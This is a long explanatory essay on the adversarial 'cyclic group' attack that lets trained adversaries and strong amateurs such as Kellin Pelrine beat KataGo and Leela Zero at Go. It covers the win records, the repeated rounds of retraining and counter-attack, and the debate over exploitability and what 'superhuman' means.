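Pelrine starts with a small group of stones in an area where the program is strong, then lets the program surround it or lures it into doing so. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* recommends giving this group just enough room to live, but says the attacker can also start from dead stones. If the group can live, the program cannot save the ring of stones around it by capturing the group.

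Next, Pelrine surrounds the ring. The outer wall can be loose at first, as long as the ring cannot break out and join the program's other stones. He then starts to fill the ring's liberties. Counting liberties at this point may suggest that the attacker is too slow to win the race, but he continues anyway because the program will probably play elsewhere. He still has to judge which of the program's threats need an answer.

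Wang and colleagues describe the aim of this stage as guaranteeing the capture before the program defends, which need not mean capturing quickly. In one of Pelrine's games on the Go server KGS, the ring still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer escape, and the capture came dozens of moves later. A long delay makes the danger harder for the search to detect.

Throughout the game, Pelrine also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result. When he plays in other corners, KataGo still evaluates the whole board on every turn, but it rates moves elsewhere above defending the ring. VICE describes his moves in those corners as a way to distract the program, although this isn't distraction in the human sense.

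### One game against KataGo

Pelrine played White in the published game against KataGo at 100,000 visits. *Human games* says that KataGo used a new network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and that this network should be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

By move 36, Pelrine had an inner group towards the top right. By move 95, he had set up a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring. KataGo's blunder was therefore failing to protect the ring later, rather than closing it.

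Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, but KataGo could still have defended. It did not do so in time, and by move 210 it could no longer save any of its stones in the top right. KataGo resigned. Pelrine had chosen about 105 moves himself.

His other games show how much the method relies on the program's misjudgment. Against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, he passed up a safe connecting move after move 95 and tried to surround the ring instead. He succeeded, but at move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing part of the wall. It missed the chance and resigned at move 199. When he gave a KataGo bot nine handicap stones, his wall had many defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones.

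A strong human opponent would probably have punished both walls. Pelrine's moves were good because of who he was playing, as are the trick plays people use against each other. A trick play loses points if the opponent answers correctly, but the game still counts if the opponent gets it wrong.

### What he won, and under what conditions

| Opponent | Conditions | Games | Pelrine's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
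| JBXKata005 | KGS, no handicap | 15 | 14 |
| JBXKata005 | KGS, with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Not stated | All |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | 1 published | 1 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | 1 published | 1 |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 9 | 6 |

Pelrine's series against JBXKata005 is the best evidence that he could win regularly. The bot, a custom version of KataGo ranked 9 dan, was the strongest available on KGS at the time, and he played it under the server's ordinary conditions for human players. He won 14 of 15 games, which gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 99.8% for his underlying win rate, so he was clearly the favourite. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

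The team did not publish the bot's search budget, so its rank is a better guide to its strength. The bot may also have been running an older network. A user called gennan, replying to RobertJasiek, supposed that the KataGo bots on KGS had not yet received the networks Wu was retraining on ring-shaped groups.

Pelrine's wins after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap are more surprising. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. The stones also made the attack harder to set up, because the bot surrounded the area of the inner group from the start, and they increased the bot's lead, so the capture had to be worth more. The wins suggest that extra stones do little to help a program that misjudges the group on which the game depends.

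The games at 100,000 visits show that he could beat programs at a strongly superhuman setting, but not how often. *Human games* presents one win against each program and doesn't give the number of attempts. His win rate on KGS can't be assumed to hold at these settings. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games, which gives an interval of roughly 30% to 93% for his win rate, so he may not even have been the favourite there.

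A single win still means a lot when ordinary play would almost never produce one. On Wang and colleagues' estimates, KataGo without search plays like a weak professional and is 1,762 Elo points below KataGo at 512 visits. The weaker player's expected share of wins across that gap is

1 / (1 + 10^(1,762/400)) ≈ 1/25,000.

Pelrine is probably no stronger than a weak professional at ordinary Go, and he won against almost 200 times as many visits. Elo predictions are unreliable over such a large gap in strength, but even if the prediction for his game is wrong by a factor of 100, luck is a poor explanation for his win.

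### Who else has done it

The team's own expert played all of these games, so it matters whether other people could win the same way. Wang and colleagues' paper lists independent human reproductions without names or ranks, but public accounts give some of those details.

| Player | Level | Opponent | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Sibicky | Strong amateur and Go teacher | One of the strongest Go programs | His own video |
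| User of the OGS forum | Apparently 5 kyu | KataGo bot at 50 playouts | Own account, with a game record |
| Poster on the video site Bilibili | Not stated | Several KataGo versions, each with nine handicap stones | Videos cited by one of the paper's authors |

*How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) introduces Sibicky's video, which he published on YouTube that April. His demonstration makes it unlikely that the method depended on something only Pelrine could do. But Sibicky is also a strong player, so his win is little evidence of whether weaker players could use the method.

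*Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* records attempts by players who were working from the adversary's published games. One user posted a series of diagrams and called the capture easy, but admitted that getting KataGo to build a big ring was "another question". Another killed a large KataGo group but still lost, having paid too little attention to the rest of the board. A successful game followed, posted with the words "I did it!" Nobody in the thread had mentioned Pelrine's games by then, so this is good evidence that people could learn the idea without his help.

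The Bilibili games would be the most impressive of these because of the nine-stone handicap, but the evidence for them is less direct. One of the paper's authors, commenting under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, said only that the poster "appears to have replicated" the attack against various versions of KataGo. The comment gives no rank, number of games or search budget.

Later in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one user wrote that people seemed to be using the strategy on the Fox Go server, and another reported seeing someone beat the bots on the analysis site AI Sensei. These reports suggest that the method spread, but neither gives the players' levels or the number of attempts, so they can't show how reliably it worked.

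### Whether an ordinary amateur could do it

FAR AI describes the strategy as "simple enough to be replicated by an amateur human player", and VICE says even intermediate players could use it. Pelrine is more cautious. Mezha.Media, citing the Financial Times, quotes him as saying that learning it is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult". *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* tells readers who want to try it, "You personally probably can't", but considers the strategy reliable for people with good basic skills.

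FAR AI's statement is true of Pelrine and Sibicky, but most amateurs are much weaker. The main evidence that an ordinary player can win with the attack is the one game by the apparent 5-kyu player. KataGo used 50 playouts in that game, well short of a superhuman setting. The win is still far beyond what a 5-kyu player would normally achieve against such a bot, and it shows that someone at that level could carry out the whole plan, though not that the same player could beat KataGo at thousands of visits.

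The adversary won without being good at Go in general, which is one reason to think weaker players might manage the attack too. But it had practised against KataGo far more than any person could. To make up for this, a person who has read a few game records has to be able to keep the wall intact, see when a threat is real, and estimate whether the ring will be big enough.

The user who captured a group and still lost shows how an ordinary player might fail. Many more failures may be unreported, since people are more likely to post a surprising win than another loss to KataGo. A fair test would teach the method to players of several ranks, then count all their games against the same network with a fixed search budget large enough for superhuman play. None of the reported wins comes from such a test. The evidence strongly supports the claim that strong amateurs can learn the attack, and makes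 it plausible that some middling players can, at least against a program that searches very little.

Playing badly isn't enough to beat KataGo. Under *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, the commenter dfan wrote that KataGo "annihilates amateurs" and that a person has to aim for the ring deliberately, with very artificial play. dfan was replying to a comparison, made by several commenters, between the attack and a poker beginner who confuses experts by being unpredictable.

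### A plan that a computer found

The main objection to Pelrine's wins is that one computer had beaten another, and Pelrine only carried out the first one's plan. This objection appears in the title of Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* made this argument with a chess example. The commenter imagined someone testing a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, millions of times until they found a winning trick. If that person then used the trick against the real Carlsen, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether they had beaten him themselves.

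The post's author saw learning the attack from a computer as normal preparation. Chess players already study their opponents' games with computers, and if a computer finds a strong reply to a favourite opening, they play it. The win still belongs to the player, as it would if the idea had come from a friend or a book. The author agreed that taking moves from an engine during the game would be cheating. But an engine used beforehand can only give the player something to remember, and since nobody can memorise a reply to every position, the player has to learn a general idea and apply it at the board.

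The author allowed for an exception. If the advice were to play two particular opening moves, after which Carlsen would have a stroke and start moving at random, following it would not count as beating him at chess, because the winner would have nothing left to do. The cyclic attack is simple to describe, but Pelrine still had to build the inner group, contain the ring and keep enough territory. He had to do this in positions that had not come up in the adversary's games, against programs that answered differently.

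The comparison with opening study is imperfect because a human opponent can also prepare, while JBXKata005 could not study Pelrine's games between rounds. This gave Pelrine an unusually one-sided advantage. However, one-sided preparation is also common in human competition, and a player who wins with a new idea keeps the win even if the opponent could not have anticipated it.

The adversary deserves most of the credit for finding the attack, and it would be misleading to present Pelrine's wins as a person independently outthinking KataGo. The wins were still genuine, because the source of his plan didn't change the rules, the position or the moves available to KataGo.

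### What a win by hand rules out

An experienced Go player commenting under Tseng thought the adversary had memorised specific sequences for setting up the ring and blamed this for its poor results against programs other than KataGo.

Pelrine's games make it very unlikely that the weakness depends on an exact sequence of moves. He won as Black and as White, with and without handicap stones, and against both KataGo and Leela Zero. When a program played an unexpected move, he could adjust his plan. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a much higher rate than the adversary's 6.1%. His ability to adapt is a likely reason, although Leela Zero had a larger search budget in the adversary's games.

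His wins also show that the attack doesn't depend on a pattern too subtle for people to notice, since he looked at the adversary's games, described the plan in ordinary Go terms and then won with it. That worry comes from image recognition, where researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that people can't see. If the adversary had been doing something similar with the exact pattern of its stones, KataGo's losses might have had little to do with Go as people understand it.

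The attack also does not need continuing access to the victim. Wang and colleagues point out that Pelrine did not have the victim's weights or the output of its policy head, and did not need to learn from a large number of its games. Access mattered for finding the attack, but afterwards the adversary's game records were enough to learn it, and people could use what they had learned from an open program against FineArt, a closed one.

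## Whether retrained versions of KataGo still lose

Most of the programs that lost to the original adversary or to Pelrine had no special training on ring-shaped groups. David Wu began giving KataGo such training in December 2022. His results matter to the dispute because a flaw that keeps returning after retraining looks less like an oversight and more like a basic gap in what the program has learned about Go.

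The pass-alive defence stopped the passing attack at once, but losses can be genuine even when the weakness behind them is easy to fix. For example, extra training corrected KataGo's mistakes in the flying dagger opening, and those were plainly mistakes at Go.

An attack may work again after retraining only because someone used a lot of computing power to find it, and a determined enough search might find a flaw in any network. The attack's return is more informative if the new wins come from the same misjudgment of rings and take little computing power to find.

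### The first repair

From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Two copies of KataGo played on from there, and the network learned from the result as usual. This gave it regular training on endangered rings, which almost never come up in its ordinary games. Go players online kept finding other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and as the collection grew to include them, the share of games starting from these positions rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

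Retraining worked well against the original adversary, though only after several hundred million training steps. Before retraining, KataGo without search had lost all 1,000 games to this adversary. A network from May 2023, also without search, lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. When that network searched with 32 visits per move, it lost none of 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. Afterward it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40 games, or 17.5% (95% interval roughly 7% to 33%). It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

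The repair had clearly helped, since the original adversary had won 72% of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at ten million visits. Each further gain in win rate also took more computing than before the repair. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

### A bigger ring

KataGo kept training on ring positions, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports two more attacks on the resulting networks. For the first, the team took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for several months, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out. This adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against the strongest network of December 2023. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training on ring positions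 had left fewer ways to win, so the adversary had to settle on a narrow one.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

The team retrained the 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network. The new version won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, using a longer and larger ring than the original attack.

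| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Extra training for the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

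The adversaries in the table differ as well as the networks, so the win rates don't establish that KataGo became easier to beat as it trained on more rings. The large-ring adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%, despite almost four times as much extra training. The December network was therefore already vulnerable to large rings, but the earlier adversary had not found this more effective attack. An adversary's win rate is only a lower limit on how often a network could lose.

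The adversary's 56% win rate against the May 2024 network may not be its limit. The team stopped training because games against a KataGo that searches heavily were taking too much compute, and the adversary was still improving at that point.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game at 65,536 visits. The adversary outlined a wide inner group in the first 63 moves, then spent more than 50 moves scattering stones around it and playing on the other side of the board. At about move 129, it began to wall in KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo closed the ring itself at move 198, which in this game also made its loss unavoidable. The adversary captured the ring at move 233 and won by 120½ points.

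So the new wins did come from the old misjudgment of rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair was arguably too small to be a fair test. Well under 1% of KataGo's training games began from special positions, because he wanted to protect its strength in normal games. The same study tried much more extensive training, called iterated adversarial training, in which KataGo and the adversary take turns learning.

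The team started with the unrepaired KataGo network of 2022 and the original adversary. KataGo trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against the adversary stopped improving. The team then froze KataGo's network and trained the adversary against it. They repeated this for nine rounds.

KataGo learned each defence quickly. In the first round, its results levelled off after about 14 GPU-days, but the team continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect record. KataGo rarely achieved one in any round, but with 256 visits it soon beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included all the games from those rounds.

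The adversaries adapted by changing the stones inside the ring. The first built a small living group there, and the second built a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary marked out its own territory, then let KataGo invade and form the ring by cutting off a small group at the edge. In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained ko fights. The last adversary usually used a tiny diamond of stones, which KataGo enclosed in a square.

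An amateur who knew how to deal with one variation of the cyclic-group attack would almost certainly know how to deal with the others, but KataGo seems to have learned to deal with each one more or less separately.

After the ninth round of defence, the team trained the adversary once more. The adversary then won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, though it had never trained against KataGo at more than 512 visits.

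The 59% figure needs careful interpretation because the final KataGo had become a weaker Go player. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the 2022 network it started from beat it in 66% of games, a gap of about 115 Elo points. An ordinary strong opponent could therefore beat this version more often than the adversary did. The adversary's wins are still evidence of a specific weakness, because they came from capturing rings with a strategy that is otherwise poor. But the result also shows that heavy training against an attack can weaken KataGo's general play, which helps explain why Wu used only a small amount of such training.

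The training may also have been less thorough than nine rounds suggests. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary got stuck and won few games once KataGo used 16 visits or more, so KataGo trained against rather weak attacks in the rounds that followed. The team stopped after the ninth round because it ran out of compute.

### Attackers that start from somewhere else

All the adversaries so far descended from one that already captured rings, so they may well have kept targeting rings even if KataGo had worse weaknesses elsewhere.

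The team partly addressed this with a check on the nine-round KataGo. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered rings, and trained it against the final KataGo without access to any of the versions in between. It still discovered rings. It also continued to leave many stones open to immediate capture, as it had early in training, and used them as part of the trap.

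The adversary also used a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary got KataGo to build a long ring that included several of these joints, surrounded it, and threatened to split one of them. KataGo completed the connection and filled its own last liberty, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones around it.

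This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, so it is strong evidence that rings remained a weak point, though it reveals little about KataGo with a lot of search. A second adversary with the same early start, trained against the December 2023 network, found a weakness unrelated to rings. In its "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the ban on repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but none of 200 against the May 2024 network, which had trained on it.

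Another adversary trained against the nine-round KataGo begins the game by passing several times, and the early critics could have objected to its wins. When it plays Black, KataGo could win at once by passing too, because White has the komi. A setting that limits when KataGo passes prevents this, and the attack no longer works as Black when the setting is off. The team expects that training with the setting off would have produced a different ring attack, but it did not test this. The large-ring adversary's wins are not open to the same objection.

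### The cost of attacking again

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* finds that defending KataGo against any fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each round of defence took at most 85 GPU-days, compared with at least 238 for each round of attack.

KataGo can only train against an attack after someone has found it. To be secure, it would have to learn every variation, because an attacker needs only one that it hasn't learned.

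Training the adversaries also took much less computing than training KataGo. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network had used about 9% as much computing as that network, including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries. On the same basis, the figure was 13% for the December 2023 network and 26% for the last of the nine-round adversaries. The extra training needed to beat the May 2024 network was only about 0.7% of what KataGo had used, though this excludes the adversary's earlier training.

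*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, says that the new attacks needed more training than an attack on an undefended KataGo. Measured by total training, this is true of every adversary that still won often against a retrained KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary that used bamboo joints took 1,401 GPU-days, fewer than the original adversary's 2,223, but it stopped winning when KataGo searched more. Retraining KataGo has therefore increased the computation needed for a reliable attack, but a research group can still train one.

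The study suggests that KataGo might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. Finding the attacks takes the most resources, so this would require a much faster way to find them. The results don't rule out this approach, but they show that neither a small number of hand-written positions nor nine rounds of practice was enough.

### Pelrine against a repaired network

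Pelrine also played KataGo again, and *Positional adversarial training* describes three games he won against the December 2023 network, which had trained on rings for a year. He had learned each attack from an adversary's games and applied it himself. He used the gift attack in one game, against KataGo at a single visit, and captured rings in the other two.

The first ring win, dated 19 May 2024, came against KataGo at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. Pelrine was copying the adversary with the narrow inner shape, and he had to lead KataGo into that exact pattern. In many of the failed attempts he had everything set up, but KataGo detected the danger in time.

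Pelrine finally succeeded at move 277 with a threat that seemed to be aimed at something other than the ring. He threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to it, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo appears to have calculated that connecting the tail would lose everything, so it let him capture the tail. It could then have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, and kept a considerable lead. Instead it played elsewhere, Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring could no longer escape.

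Pelrine found the large ring much easier. On 4 July 2024 he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a big ring with an eye of its own, and he gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo would have to search further ahead to find the capture. KataGo had a last chance at move 232, when it could have forced a seki between the ring and one of his groups and then had time to capture another group. It missed this, lost the ring at move 253 and resigned.

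These games show that a strong amateur could still beat a repaired KataGo at a superhuman setting. They don't give a reliable win rate, because the page presents one win at each setting and the attempts that led up to it. Pelrine also played the December 2023 network rather than the May 2024 one, to compare the difficulty with his earlier attempts. The December network had not been trained on the positions Wu added in February.

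### What is known about the networks of 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published test of the cyclic attack against any KataGo network released in 2025 or 2026. The last known results against the official networks are from the summer of 2024, when the adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits and Pelrine beat the older one on 4 July.

In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing a larger network with 28 blocks of layers, which they expected to be much stronger. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* did not test it, because that would have required merging a new version of KataGo into the researchers' modified code. KataGo's public training site announced another strong 28-block network in March 2026 and a larger 40-block one in April. An outside contributor trained the March network mostly on KataGo's public data, which includes games that start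 from ring positions, so that network probably has some of the same resistance to the attack.

The site's list of updates, which runs to April 2026, doesn't mention rings. It shows rising ratings, but those come from games between KataGo networks. None of these opponents plays to set the trap, so a network could gain hundreds of points without getting better at avoiding it.

KataGo also released transformer-based networks around the end of July 2026. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis, promises its customers "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but this claim is about fights in general. The transformer program that the researchers built in 2024 also lost to the cyclic attack, so the new design alone is no reason to think the problem is gone.

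KataGo's developer, David Wu, addresses this most directly in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast. He says that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay" and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the issue "still unsolved" as a research problem. The article is undated, and the host places the original research "a year or two ago", so Wu may have been describing older networks than the current ones.

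Wu doubts a complete fix because there are so many possible combinations. A race to capture can involve three or four groups at once, with different numbers of shared and unshared liberties, eyes of different sizes, and ko fights. If each of six such features could take just five values, there would be 15,625 cases, not counting differences in the size of the ring. Training can cover most of them and still leave a few in which the network is badly wrong.

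KataGo can seem almost fixed in ordinary use and still be vulnerable. A person who reviews games with it may never meet a position it still misplays, while an adversary trains for hundreds of GPU-days to find one and then steers every game towards it. The May 2024 network almost never lost to the attack it was trained against, but it lost more than half its games to the next one. The current networks would probably also lose to a newly trained adversary, but nobody seems to have published games that test this. It is harder to guess whether a person could still win without a computer's help during play, because Pelrine's success depended on studying an adversary's games, and no adversary trained against the newer networks has appeared.

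## What the defeat does and does not show about KataGo's strength

KataGo still has trouble with cyclic groups after several attempts at retraining, yet it beats nearly everyone who doesn't exploit this weakness. Most people who have looked at the cyclic games agree that KataGo lost them, but disagree about what the losses mean for its strength, and especially about whether it should still be called "superhuman".

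### Who accepted the wins, and who objected

David Wu had objected to the early claims about the passing attack, so his response to the cyclic attack carries some weight. Wang and colleagues list him among the people who independently confirmed it. In RobertJasiek's forum thread about Pelrine's wins, Wu said that for his edited positions he had looked at KataGo's prediction of who would own each point, which shows which groups it expects to survive. He also warned that KataGo's newest network, which had trained on ring positions, was "probably still quite exploitable" by someone who set the trap far enough ahead.

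Go players reacted in much the same way. RobertJasiek opened the thread with "Congratulations!" and later challenged Wu only on the explanation, asking how anyone could know what a network had learned wrongly without taking it apart. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" Neither doubted that KataGo had lost. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* calls the games "shocking" because KataGo lost from positions that a weak player could easily have won.

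Adam Gleave also had an exchange with a player of about 4 dan who thought KataGo had clearly won the passing game he had seen. Gleave pointed him to a cyclic game. In a reply, apparently the same player called that game fascinating and did not dispute the result.

Other people could check the claims. Wang and colleagues published their code and many game records. Their public bot on KGS captured rings in ordinary games against other people's bots, and it lost to novices, as the team had reported.

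ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Wang and colleagues after peer review and chose it for an oral presentation, which only a minority of accepted papers receive. Its reviewers judge methods and evidence and are not Go referees, so their approval supports the win rates and experiments more than it supports any view of what counts as a proper game.

Thubron wrote in the article *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* that the human triumph "could be tarnished" because another computer had found the flaw. A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* praised the research but called the post's framing "pretty misleading", because the human winners were using a strategy that had taken a great deal of computing to find.

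These objections concern who deserves credit for the wins and what people concluded from them. None of the critics argues that KataGo really won, as many of them did about the passing games. The evidence that people accepted the wins comes mostly from online discussions in English, and nobody seems to have surveyed professional players. It supports the claim that acceptance was wide, but not that it was unanimous.

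### What people mean by "superhuman"

If a superhuman program is one that no person can beat regularly, KataGo was not superhuman before its retraining, because Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on it. This contrasts with Lee Sedol's description of such programs, quoted by Tseng, as an "entity that cannot be defeated". Lee, one of the world's best players, had lost to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016.

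*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* takes this position and gives a second reason for doubt. Liberties and living groups are among the first ideas a Go player learns, and its author had been "utterly certain" that strong programs had learned them robustly. A program that misjudges whether a large group is alive has not done so, even if it beats professionals.

The scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *David beats Go-liath*. He writes that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied partly on huge amounts of data without real depth. He takes Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. He quotes Stuart Russell, who told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell also co-wrote a paper that calls these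 programs superhuman in its title, so the disagreement is not simply between the research team and its critics.

Marcus's point about new circumstances is well supported. KataGo failed on a kind of position that was rare in its training, and retraining seems to have taught it one variation at a time. This evidence gives less support to the claim that KataGo lacks understanding in general. RobertJasiek remarked that "human understanding has gaps and AI understanding has - possibly other - gaps". A gap in one area, even a basic one, is weak evidence about how KataGo judges the many positions it gets right.

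Most of the team, and Wu, prefer to qualify the word "superhuman" instead of dropping it. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted news story from July 2024, Gleave says he "definitely wrestled with" the question and that the team now says "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wang and colleagues also distinguish average-case from worst-case performance. They had expected the two to be unusually close in Go, where every opponent is trying to make the program lose.

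KataGo's average win rate depends on who it plays. Suppose, for illustration, that people who use the cyclic attack win 93% of their games against KataGo and everyone else wins 2%. If one opponent in 100 uses the attack, KataGo still wins 97% of its games overall. If one in ten uses it, KataGo wins 89%. More than half of its opponents would have to use the attack before KataGo lost as often as it won. This is why the program can stay far ahead of human players in everyday use while losing badly to a few of them. It could also stop being "superhuman on average" without any change to the program, if enough of its opponents started using the attack.

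One commenter in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* described KataGo at 100,000 visits as "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness". This description is clumsier than a single label, but it makes the condition explicit.

In the Scientific American story, Huan Zhang, a computer scientist outside the team, says the human wins might "superficially suggest" that people keep important cognitive advantages over AI. He thinks the more important lesson is how little anyone understands these systems. Pelrine won with a plan that another program discovered, which supports Zhang's caution.

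### Measuring the worst case

Researchers have a precise term for the worst case. The exploitability of a player is how much better the best possible opponent does against that player than perfect play guarantees. For a player *P*, it is

max over all opponents *B* of *u*(*B*, *P*) − *v*,

where *u*(*B*, *P*) is *B*'s expected result against *P*, and *v* is the minimax value of the game, the result that *B* would get if both sides played perfectly.

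One example is a rock-paper-scissors program that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game's minimax value is 0.

| Opponent always plays | Expected result against the program |
| --- | --- |
| Rock | ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0 |
| Paper | ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ |
| Scissors | ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −¼ |

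Always playing paper is the best reply, so the program's exploitability is ¼. A program that chose each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of 0. The opponent who always plays paper beats the program but is much easier to exploit, because anyone who notices the habit can win every round with scissors.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculation is feasible only for some much simpler games, while Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. But any actual opponent's results against KataGo give a lower bound on its exploitability, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

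With a komi that rules out ties, the same colour wins every game between perfect players, though nobody knows which. Two perfect players who swap colours after each game therefore each win half of them, so the minimax value is 0.5 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. KataGo's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent's win rate against it exceeds 0.5. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, the adversary's 72% win rate gives a lower bound of about 0.22, although a sample of 50 games leaves a wide margin of error.

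KataGo's exploitability is 0.47, and the best human player would do no better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the top-ranked human would win only about 2% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Since KataGo is one of that person's possible opponents, the person's exploitability is at least 0.48. A beginner who placed stones at random would score close to 0.5. Exploitability therefore doesn't show whether KataGo or a professional is the better Go player, because it is near the maximum for both.

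KataGo is unusual in how little Go its exploiter needs to know. A program of novice strength beat it 97% of the time, whereas an opponent would have to be far better than the best human to beat that human 98% of the time by ordinary means. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* expresses a similar doubt about chess, that Magnus Carlsen has any flaw a generally weak player could exploit in this way.

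Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a related method to estimate how exploitable a copy of AlphaZero was. Their opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 search visits, so KataGo was not the first strong Go program to lose regularly to a specially trained opponent. The KataGo result goes further because KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin, while the copy may not have been superhuman at all.

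Some of the argument about the post when it was titled *Go has been un-solved* came from confusing strength with perfect play. Commenters pointed out that a game is solved only when people know the result of perfect play, which has never been true of Go on a full board. Strong programs had beaten every human without solving the game. Wang and colleagues also assume that perfect play is out of reach in Go, so KataGo was bound to have weak spots, and the open question was how hard they would be to find.

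### The novice who beat the adversary

The adversary could have beaten KataGo by being a better Go player. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a win an attack, even if training the better player took far less computing. They looked for a non-transitive pattern, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some other player, and that player beats the adversary. They also tracked how much computing the adversary used, so that simply training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply would not count as success.

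*Human games* records two games in which Tony Wang, one of the two lead authors and a novice at Go, beat the finished cyclic adversary, by 65½ points as White and by 36½ as Black. He had beaten the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each game, so the cyclic adversary probably plays somewhat better Go, but still not well.

| Stronger in this pairing | Weaker in this pairing | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
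| Cyclic adversary | KataGo at 4,096 visits | 973 wins in 1,000 games |
| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Top professionals | Estimated through games with other programs |
| Top professionals | A novice | Ordinary difference in skill |
| A novice | Cyclic adversary | 2 wins in 2 games |

Two games would be weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the adversary's rank of about 17 kyu after its 2,300 public games on KGS. Its human opponents had an advantage because the adversary predicted their replies as if they were KataGo playing without search, so it often planned for the wrong moves. The team doubts that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some of KataGo's other networks. That is a conjecture, but a strong Go player could beat a novice without predicting the novice's moves accurately.

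In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Many researchers expected fewer such cycles in Go. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real games become more transitive as players improve, so results between very strong players should fit a consistent ranking. Wang and colleagues also cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play eventually reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training differs from these idealised forms, and it left the program vulnerable to an opponent that most amateurs could beat.

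The expectation still holds for many pairings. KataGo's own networks, for example, rank in much the same order of strength at different search budgets. The cyclic adversary breaks this order because it plays to exploit one mistake rather than to play well overall.

Pelrine, a strong amateur, forms a second triangle with KataGo and professional players. He beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would normally beat him. This triangle doesn't include the adversary program, so the doubt about that program's predictions doesn't apply.

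### A fixed opponent with one blind spot

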